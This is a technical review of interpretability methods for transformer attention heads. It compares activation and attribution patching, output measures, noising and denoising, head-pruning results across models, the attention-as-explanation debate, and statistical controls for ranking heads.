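| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
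| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but the effect of head 0.10 has the wrong sign. On clean prompts, this head helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling that the name is repeated. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention largely disappears under noise. They suggest that the noise may stop the head from working normally because a head in the first layer receives the noisy embedding directly.

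The name movers gave clearer evidence. On clean prompts, they put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. After a token swap, the pattern was the same but with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the weight was split, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after a token swap but only 49% after noise. Noise evidently did more than hide who the subject was, since putting that information back did not fully restore the behaviour. They prefer token swaps mainly for this reason. The model could ordinarily receive a swapped prompt, while noisy embeddings are unlike anything it was trained on.

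The second comparison used the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" and should choose a number above 45. For the token swap, Zhang and Nanda replaced "45" with "01", so that almost any number would be correct. They measured the logit difference as the summed logits of the later years minus those of the earlier ones. Over 300 prompts, they identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4 as helpful and none as harmful using the swap. Using noise, they identified 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1 and 10.4 as helpful, and 6.1, 8.6 and 9.5 as harmful.

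Zhang and Nanda call the two sets "mostly disjoint", and only three of ten heads in the full lists appear under both methods. But those three are among the five heads that each method found helpful, so the methods disagree less than the phrase suggests. The noise results were also less consistent across measures, since head 6.1 counted as harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability and KL divergence.

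Zhang and Nanda also judged the swap results more credible because earlier studies of the greater-than task had found four of the same five heads. This argument is partly circular because those studies had also replaced the year with "01". The attention patterns of the name movers are better evidence, since they show that the noise disturbs the model and don't depend on any earlier list of heads.

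Noise produces stronger peaks than token swaps on some tasks and weaker ones on others. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token swaps gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only where no similar token of the right length exists. The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise the model can still find the right answer, so patching has nothing to restore.

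### Logit difference, probability and divergence

In the IOI results with token swaps, the probability measure did not detect head 11.10, which works against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda traced this to the fact that probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A harmful head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as detected, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. Under noise, the right name started at 0.13, so its probability could fall further, and the measure detected the head. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the measure detected neither harmful head. The logit difference has no such lower limit and still detected both.

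Probability also makes equal contributions look unequal. Suppose only two names are possible and a head adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference was −1 without the head, the probability of the right name rises from 27% to 73%. If it was 4, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. The head's apparent importance therefore depends on what the rest of the model contributes. Accuracy is even coarser than probability because it changes only when the model's top answer changes.

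The logit difference has its own weakness. If the two prompts are mirror images, the difference might be 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model, so that every word gets the same logit, brings the difference to 0. As Nanda points out, that looks like recovering half of the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake, because a patch that carries the right information should raise the logit for "Mary" and not just lower the one for "John".

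KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, so it registers any change in the prediction, including changes that have nothing to do with the task. Zhang and Nanda compute the effect of a patch as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{corrupted}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{patched}})$$

which is positive when the patch brings the predictions closer to those of the clean run. They consider this a reasonable choice for finding circuits. But when they replaced the two names in the first clause, KL divergence missed heads 10.7 and 11.10, as did probability, and only the logit difference found them. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since each costs little once the model has run, and they give most weight to the logit difference where the measures disagree.

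### Noising and denoising

Zhang and Nanda always copied clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. These terms refer to the direction of patching, not to Gaussian noise, which is only one way to make a corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits that the two directions can give opposite results.

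In both the OR circuit and the AND circuit, components A and B feed a third component that produces the behaviour. A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The OR circuit needs only one of them to produce the behaviour, while the AND circuit needs both.

| Run | A | B | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | on | on | behaviour | behaviour |
| Clean, with A noised | off | on | behaviour | none |
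| Corrupted | off | off | none | none |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | on | off | behaviour | none |

In the OR circuit, noising A has no effect because B still works, but denoising A fully restores the behaviour. In the AND circuit, noising A destroys the behaviour, but denoising it has no effect because B is still off. The same holds for B. A researcher who only noised would miss both components of the OR circuit, and one who only denoised would miss both components of the AND circuit. Redundant heads in a transformer resemble an OR circuit, while heads that depend on one another's output often resemble an AND circuit.

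Researchers often say that noising finds the activations that are necessary for a behaviour and denoising finds those that are sufficient. Both labels depend on the pair of prompts and on the state of the rest of the model. In the OR circuit, A is not necessary while B is on, but it becomes necessary when B is off. Finding that A is not necessary is therefore a poor reason to call it unimportant.

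A component that is "sufficient" in a denoising experiment may still depend on other components, and it may be sufficient for only some pairs of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, denoising the neuron restores "Prize", because the neuron's saved activation was computed using the head's output in the clean run. Denoising the head does not restore "Prize", because the word "Peace" is still missing. If the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel", denoising the head is enough.

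### The normalised score

A change of 2 in the logit difference means little unless one knows how far apart the clean and corrupted runs were. Researchers therefore often divide by that gap:

$$s=\frac{LD_{\mathrm{patched}}-LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{LD_{\mathrm{clean}}-LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patched run matches the corrupted one, and 1 means it matches the clean one. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and denoising a head raises it to −0.5. The score is (−0.5 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.3, so the patch recovers 30% of the gap.

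The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If denoising another head lowers the logit difference from −2 to −2.5, its score is −0.1. A head like 10.7, whose normal output works against the right answer, should have a negative score. A score above 1 means that the patched run favours the right answer more strongly than the clean run. The 104% recovery after Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads is a score of 1.04. This can happen when the patch restores helpful heads but leaves heads that normally work against the right answer in their corrupted state. For the same reason, the scores of separate heads need not add up to 1.

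The formula also works for noising, but then a head with no effect scores 1 and a head whose corrupted output completely reverses the answer scores 0. In the role-swapping experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. If we use −3.55, the negative of the clean value, as the corrupted baseline, the score is 0.39/7.10, or about 0.05. Some researchers report one minus this number, so that a larger score always means a larger effect.

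The score is unreliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small. If they differ by only 0.1, a chance fluctuation of 0.2 gives a score of 2. Averaging the logit differences over many prompts before dividing is safer than averaging the scores of single prompts, because a few prompts with tiny gaps can dominate an average of scores.

### Interactions between a head and the rest of the model

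Real heads rarely form a pure AND or OR circuit, but the disagreement between noising and denoising is measurable for any head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the interaction effect. Let $Y(c)$ and $Y(r)$ be the logit differences in the clean and corrupted runs. Let $Y(c;h_r)$ be the logit difference in the clean run with head $h$'s output from the corrupted run, and $Y(r;h_c)$ the reverse. Then

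$$\mathrm{INT}=\underbrace{\big[Y(c)-Y(c;h_r)\big]}_{\text{noising effect}}-\underbrace{\big[Y(r;h_c)-Y(r)\big]}_{\text{denoising effect}}$$

If the behaviour is scored as 1 and its absence as 0, the interaction for component A is −1 in the OR circuit and +1 in the AND circuit. It is 0 when the head contributes the same amount regardless of what the rest of the model does.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how far apart the two runs are:

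$$|\mathrm{INT}|\le\|\delta_h\|\,\|\delta_{\mathrm{rest}}\|\,K$$

Here $\delta_h$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is the change in everything else that reaches the residual stream at that point. $K$ is the largest curvature of the later computation, a measure of how far it departs from a straight line. Noising and denoising nearly agree if the prompts are close together or the later layers act almost linearly between them. In the paper's experiment, as the patched outputs of six IOI heads moved gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

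This can change which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each effect and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by a single word, the correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the correlation for unrelated names was 0.15.

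When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, raising the logit difference by 2.575. Its noising effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest. By contrast, all nine heads that help detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 did by denoising. A prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol has no repeated name and no "Mary" to copy, so restoring one of these heads has little effect. Zhang and Nanda detected head 5.5 by denoising, but their corrupted prompt still contained both original names and repeated one of them.

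Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect pure and treat the noising effect as the pure effect plus an interaction. This description depends on using the corrupted prompt as the baseline. If we swap the labels of the two prompts, the same algebra makes noising the pure effect, so neither direction measures what a head does independently of its context. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for reporting the interaction as a result instead of trying to remove it. A large interaction shows that a claim about the head depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

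Patching between similar prompts ranks heads consistently but hides whatever the prompts have in common. Very different prompts expose more of the mechanism, but the results then depend more on the direction of patching. Artificial test models may hide this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, and 99 had almost no interaction effects. A patching method that works well on such models could still give misleading rankings in a trained one.

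### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every head and position. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed with colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. For an activation $a$ and a measure $m$, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of denoising is

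$$\Delta m\approx(a_{\mathrm{clean}}-a_{\mathrm{corrupted}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\mathrm{corrupted}}$$

The gradient gives the change in the measure for a very small change in each entry of the activation. Multiplying it by the difference in activation between the two runs estimates the effect of the full patch, assuming the slope stays constant. One run on each prompt supplies all the activations, and one backward pass through the corrupted run supplies all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this makes the GPT-2 XL example about 30,000 times faster. To estimate noising effects instead, the researcher takes the gradients in the clean run.

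Attribution patching gives an exact estimate only if the measure changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Suppose a later neuron stays off until a head's output passes 1 and then rises with it. If the output is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, patching the clean output into the corrupted run turns the neuron on. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching would estimate no effect.

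On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were close to the results of real patching for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and layer normalisation adds to the error because it rescales the entire vector. The first MLP in this model seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and moving from one word to another is more like a jump than a small change.

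Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, caused a different error. When other heads fully compensate for a patch, real patching shows almost no effect. But the compensation is nonlinear, so an estimate based on the gradient at the starting point can be large and sometimes has the wrong sign. Nanda regards this as partly an advantage, because it helps researchers notice a redundant head that real patching would hide.

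These tests cover one task in a small model, and Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses. For that purpose, missing an important head is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because actual patching can correct a false positive but won't be run on a head that has already been ruled out. Attribution patching also cannot show how heads work together, since it adds up their effects as if each acted alone. A sensible procedure for a large model is to estimate every head's effect in both directions, then actually patch the highest-ranked heads from each direction.

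## How many heads a model can lose

Published estimates of the share of heads a transformer can lose range from a fifth to four fifths. They differ partly because researchers run different experiments, and a model can do well in one and badly in another. Some researchers remove one head, test the model, and restore the head before removing the next. Others remove many heads together before testing the model. Pruning studies may also keep training the model while removing heads, which lets the remaining weights adapt.

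### Removing heads from a finished model

In 2019, Michel and colleagues tested removing heads one at a time and together in two models. The first translated English into French. Its encoder, which processes the English sentence, and its decoder, which produces the French one, each had six layers of self-attention with 16 heads per layer. The decoder had another six layers that attended to the encoder's output. The second model was BERT, a 144-head Google model that processes a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. They trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

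"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) zeroed the 96 self-attention heads of a translation model's encoder one at a time and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. With 96 tests at a threshold of p < 0.01, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

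In each of these tests the other 95 heads were still in place, and they may have supplied the same information or compensated for the loss. The effects of removing single heads are a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. The published effects add up to about +2.6 BLEU, so if they were independent, an encoder with no self-attention would translate better than the intact one. But when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's self-attention heads together, the BLEU score fell to around 30.

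*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measures the same gap in newer models that process both images and text, using images that conflict with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating all 21 changed the answer, no single ablation did. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single ablations still lowered the learned answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so a measure that counts only changed answers would have missed most of these contributions.

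There are too many possible combinations of heads to test them all, so Michel and colleagues needed an order in which to remove them. They scored each head by how sensitive the loss $L$ is to the head's switch $\xi_h$:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is essentially attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. Taking the absolute value stops examples where the head helps from cancelling out examples where it hurts. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first worked better than ordering heads by the effect of removing each one alone.

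The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads in this way, and BERT about 40%, before performance dropped sharply. BERT's limit depended on the task. It was about 50% for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and for recognising paraphrases, and about 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

Michel and colleagues also cut each layer down to its best head, one layer at a time. This had little effect in most layers, but doing it to the last layer of encoder–decoder attention lowered the translation score by 13.56 BLEU. That figure understates the loss, because they chose the best head using the same sentences they scored. When they chose it on one year's test set and scored it on the next year's, the loss was 18.89 BLEU. With separate sentences for choosing and scoring, half of the translation model's layers and all of BERT's could be cut to one head without a significant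 change in performance.

The surplus of heads seems to develop during training. Michel and colleagues pruned versions of a smaller German–English model taken after each pass through the training data. After the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

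### Pruning while the model keeps training

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads from an English–Russian translation model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training the finished model with a penalty on open gates:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i P(g_i\neq 0)$$

The number of open gates gives training no gradient, so Voita and colleagues made each gate random during training and penalised the probability that it was open. A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ closes more gates, and nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. When they gated only the encoder's 48 self-attention heads, they removed 38 of them, which lowered BLEU by 0.15.

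The original model may still have relied on those 38 heads, because the encoder's other weights kept changing as the gates closed, so the surviving heads could learn to do what the others had done. Voita and colleagues saw signs of this. As fewer heads remained, some functions "drifted" to other heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. Freezing the decoder kept the lost functions from moving there, but they could still move within the encoder. Measuring how much the original model depended on the 38 heads would require removing them from it without further training.

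In another experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads in the encoder and decoder. They then trained new models from random weights, with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones:

| Heads kept, out of 144 | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

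The models trained from scratch did worse at every size, by up to half a point. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few. If so, extra heads can help during training even if the finished model doesn't need them.

*Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) measures the effects of removing heads and of further training separately in a small classification model. With 32 heads, the model was 81.95% accurate. Cutting it to 10 heads lowered accuracy to 71.69%, with large differences between training runs, and further training raised it to 81.50%. The accuracy after further training therefore understates the immediate effect of removing the 22 heads. Models that had 10 heads from the start reached 82.13%, so the extra heads gave no advantage in training here, unlike in translation. The experiment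 covers one small model and two tasks, and it does not establish when extra heads help.

### The claim that 70 to 90% of BERT's heads are removable

In their January 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng give a much higher figure for BERT, writing that Michel and colleagues could remove 70 to 90% of its heads with minimal loss of performance. They repeat the range in their conclusion as a robust finding about attention heads in general. The original paper doesn't support that range. Michel and colleagues found limits of 40 to 60%, depending on the task, and wrote that "the majority of heads must remain to avoid catastrophic drops in performance".

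The only result close to removing 90% of heads comes from cutting a single layer to one head. In BERT, this removes 11 of the layer's 12 heads, or 92%, but less than 8% of the heads in the model. The result doesn't show what would happen if every layer were cut to one head at once.

Voita and colleagues removed 38 heads from the encoder, which were 79% of its self-attention heads but only 26% of all the model's attention heads. When they pruned all types of attention, they removed 69 of 144 heads, or 48%, with no loss of BLEU. Kadem and Zheng mistakenly report the 79% as a share of the whole model, which also includes MLPs and embeddings.

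### Large language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also find that large language models often maintain their scores on broad tests after losing a moderate number of well-chosen heads. But a few heads can matter a great deal for a particular task, and the percentage of heads a model can lose varies across tasks and models.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with up to 14 billion parameters. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of its original level on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They chose the heads separately for each input, and a head that is inactive on one text may be needed on another, so the result does not mean that 12% of the heads could be permanently deleted. The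 researchers cite earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from the code-sharing site GitHub.

Some models can even lose entire attention layers with little drop in accuracy. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing up to eight attention layers lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 in most cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 12 lowered it by up to 0.13 for Mistral 7B and the Llama models, and by up to 0.23 for Qwen. Removing more layers did not always lower accuracy further. On a set of film reviews, Qwen-3 4B lost 0.13 with eight layers removed but less than 0.04 with 16. A single good score on a classification task is therefore weak evidence that the removed layers did nothing.

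Other tasks are much more fragile. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 query heads, and *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of zeroing five that its method had picked out for mathematics. The model's score fell by 40.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 60.2 points on arithmetic, but by only 1.0 on general tasks. A general benchmark alone would have shown little of this damage. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means gave similar results, so the drop was not specific to zero ablation. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, with a standard deviation nearly as large, and had little effect on arithmetic.

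Removing a single head can matter too. *SEAL* (2025) tested LongChat-7B on finding a number of up to five digits in a long text. Pruning one head sometimes raised or lowered accuracy by 20% or more. In Michel and colleagues' translation encoder, no single removal lowered the BLEU score of 36 by more than 0.53 points. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, since retrieving one number depends on a narrower skill than translating a sentence.

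The measure that guides the pruning also affects how many heads seem removable. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compares two measures for pruning GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. One is the quality of predictions on Wikipedia text, and the other is accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Fewer heads could be removed when LAMBADA accuracy guided the pruning, but that accuracy then stayed the same or rose slightly. Removing heads at random cut GPT-2 XL's LAMBADA accuracy from 0.61 to 0.20. These models can evidently lose some heads without doing worse on a given task, but not just any set of that size.

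Pruning by either measure also left the models less able to reproduce memorised passages from their training data. The removed heads had therefore contributed to this ability, even though removing them barely changed the measure that guided the pruning.

The results also vary by model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how mean-ablating between 8 and 64 heads affects accuracy on logic problems. In Qwen3, ablating heads with an identified role reduced accuracy far more than ablating other heads. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply in both cases.

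How well a model tolerates losing heads also depends on its size, at least on the IOI task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the correct name, taking away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network compensated fully, so the logit difference did not fall. In the 12-billion-parameter version, it fell by 0.38. Small models are therefore a poor guide to how well large ones tolerate losing heads, and the largest models in all of these studies are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

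A "head" in a recent pruning study may be a larger unit than it was in 2019. In models with grouped-query attention, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a set of keys and values together with all the query heads that share it. Counts of removed heads are therefore comparable only if the unit is the same.

### Attention patterns as a guide to importance

Kadem and Zheng say that a head's attention pattern does not reveal whether the model needs that head, and that the model can often do without heads whose patterns are readable. They rely partly on a 2019 dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, which is a different question.

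*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and pass a hidden state along. An attention layer weighted the state at each word and combined the states into a prediction. The paper compared these weights with two other measures of each word's importance: the gradient of the prediction, and how much removing the word changed the prediction. The rankings agreed only weakly. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37.

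Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Another set highlighted "was", and the model still classified the review as negative with the same confidence. They argued that if both sets lead to the same output, neither can be said to explain it.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased attention weights in text classifiers and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, as expected if attention indicates importance. But in 84 to 90% of cases, neither erasure changed the model's decision. When they erased several weights in turn, an order based on gradients often changed the decision sooner than starting with the largest weights. They concluded that attention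 "noisily predicts" importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each review instead of training a model to produce them. A 179-word text has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so a search unsurprisingly finds other weights that preserve it. An explanation also doesn't have to be the only possible one. On two news datasets, uniform attention did almost as well as learned attention, which made these datasets useless for testing whether attention explains a model's output.

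Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained models to keep the original predictions while using different attention weights. To test whether the weights carried useful information, they gave both sets to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on one medical dataset, it did equally well with both. Learned attention was therefore not arbitrary in most of these models, though that doesn't make it a complete explanation of a decision. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes how the debate continued and cites later work that found the answer depends heavily on the task.

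None of these three studies tested a transformer. All three used recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace also tested convolutional networks and a simple model that averages word vectors, and Serrano and Smith also tested convolutional networks and models with no encoder. Kadem and Zheng nevertheless credit Serrano and Smith with measuring a correlation across BERT's heads.

The studies tested which words mattered to a prediction, whereas ablating a head tests whether the head matters. But part of their warning applies to transformers. In a recurrent network, the state at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a large attention weight there does not mean the model relied on that word. In Jain and Wallace's averaging model, which does not combine information from different words before attention, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65.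 Transformer layers also combine information from different words, so a late head that attends to the position of "Mary" may be collecting information about the whole sentence.

Voita and colleagues studied heads directly and found nearly the opposite of what Kadem and Zheng report. They called a head confident if it usually put a large share of its attention on one token, and estimated its importance by tracing the model's prediction back through the network. Confident heads tended to be important. Many were positional, meaning that their largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations. The best head for linking a verb to its object found the right word in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common relative position.

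When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder, heads with positional and grammatical functions were removed last. With only 17 of 48 heads left, every function they had identified was still present. Kadem and Zheng's review, however, places positional heads among the least important in the Voita study. The main exception to the pattern was a first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in a sentence. It was the most important head in its layer, although its attention was spread out.

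Voita and colleagues looked for functions mainly in heads they had already ranked as important, so they may have missed readable patterns in the others. They also trained the model further during pruning, so a surviving head may have acquired its function then. Their results for translation encoders may not hold for language models.

In language models, a very clear attention pattern may even mean that a head does little. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to the head. If the value at the first token is close to zero, the head's output is too. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such heads as "dumping grounds" for surplus attention and good candidates for pruning. Voita and colleagues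 excluded the end-of-sentence marker from their measure of confidence because it is not a real word. Without a similar exclusion for the first token, a sink head would count as highly confident.

Averaging attention over many heads can also hide changes in a few of them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model told not to use a certain word. On average, the model's heads gave the forbidden word 1.1% of their attention when the model used the word and 1.2% when it avoided it. Attention could have made no difference, or the average could have hidden changes in a few heads.

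An average over all heads can also shift when the unpruned heads have not changed. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), randomly pruning 70% of heads reduced the average attention to the first token from 0.421 to 0.146. Zeroing a head's weights makes its attention uniform, so the pruned heads add almost nothing to this average. If the unpruned 30% behaved exactly as before, they would contribute about 0.126 of the 0.146.

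The size of a head's output is a better guide to whether it is inactive than its attention pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models by zeroing the heads each one selected. Dividing the average length of a head's output vector by the average for its layer was the best method in 8 models and among the top three in 13. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of the total on average, including heads that spread their attention over several tokens with values near zero. Heads with small outputs are good candidates for removal, though the model may not use every head with a large output.

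## Testing whether an effect belongs to the chosen heads

If researchers ablate a model's heads one at a time and rank them by the damage, some head will always come first. It may rank first only because of the prompts they happened to choose. Even a real effect may have little to do with the task, because removing certain heads damages almost everything a model does. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare results across new prompts, other heads and other tasks.

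### Chance and the top of a ranking

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for a task, and each measured effect is noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five largest effects would still average about 0.11 nats, because the researcher picked the largest. On new prompts, the effects of the same five heads would average about zero.

Testing each head for statistical significance doesn't remove the problem. If the 96 tests by Michel and colleagues were independent, they had a 62% probability of producing at least one false positive at p < 0.01. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B at the same threshold would produce about ten false positives on average, compared with about one for 96 tests. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that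 attend to earlier copies of the current word, and required p < 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

Wessel used a permutation test, which allows for heads whose effects rise and fall together. For each matched pair of prompts, Wessel scored every head by the change in logit difference after patching it. If a head has no consistent effect, its scores are as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the sign of each pair's scores with probability one half, recomputes every head's average, and records the largest. Wessel repeated this 5,000 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those largest averages. With ten examples in the prompt, 29 of Gemma 2-2B's 208 heads passed.

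An effect that passes a corrected threshold can still be tiny. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares removing heads that seemed to help with ambiguous words against removing baseline heads. In a 14-million-parameter model, removing the target heads did measurably more damage. In a 410-million-parameter model, the extra damage was very small, and there was none in the layer that handled the task best.

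### New prompts and matched heads

Researchers can also guard against chance by choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another. Huang, whose study of GPT-2 small exposed the misplaced hook, did this for the copying task. In one such prompt, "river chair apple stone. river chair apple", the model should continue with "stone". Huang used 100 prompts for discovery and another 100 for the final measurement. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery prompts were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0.

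Huang compared these five heads with two sets of controls. For the random control, Huang drew five heads from all 144 and repeated the draw 1,000 times. For the layer-matched control, Huang made 1,000 draws of three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, excluding the chosen heads.

| Heads | Mean drop per head on held-out prompts (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
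| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (5th to 95th percentile of draws) |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (5th to 95th percentile of draws) |

These figures average the effects of separate ablations, so they don't show what would happen if all five heads were ablated together. A drop of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third.

None of the control sets matched the chosen five. If $k$ of $B$ draws do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is

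$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

which here is 1/1001, or about 0.001. Without the added ones, the result would be exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same correction because it keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold.

This p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because any five heads at the top of a stable ranking would pass the test, even if their effects were small. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The top five on one half were therefore almost certain to be near the top on the other, and hardly any random set could equal them. The effect sizes are more informative. The chosen heads had about eight times the effect of other heads in the same layers, so depth alone does not explain the difference.

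The held-out prompts also came from the same generator as the discovery prompts, so they can reveal whether a result depended on the particular prompts sampled, but not whether a head matters only for this artificial format. Michel and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing the effects of removing single heads on two test sets from different kinds of text. In both of their models, the effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5.

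### Choosing the control heads

Comparing chosen heads with random ones is a stricter test when researchers choose the heads by a criterion other than the effect being tested. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two kinds of heads that might let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. They identified induction heads by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens. They identified function-vector heads by patching each head's average output on a task into prompts whose examples had shuffled labels, then measuring how far this restored the right answer. To use different tasks for selection and evaluation, they scored the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the effects of ablation on 19 others.

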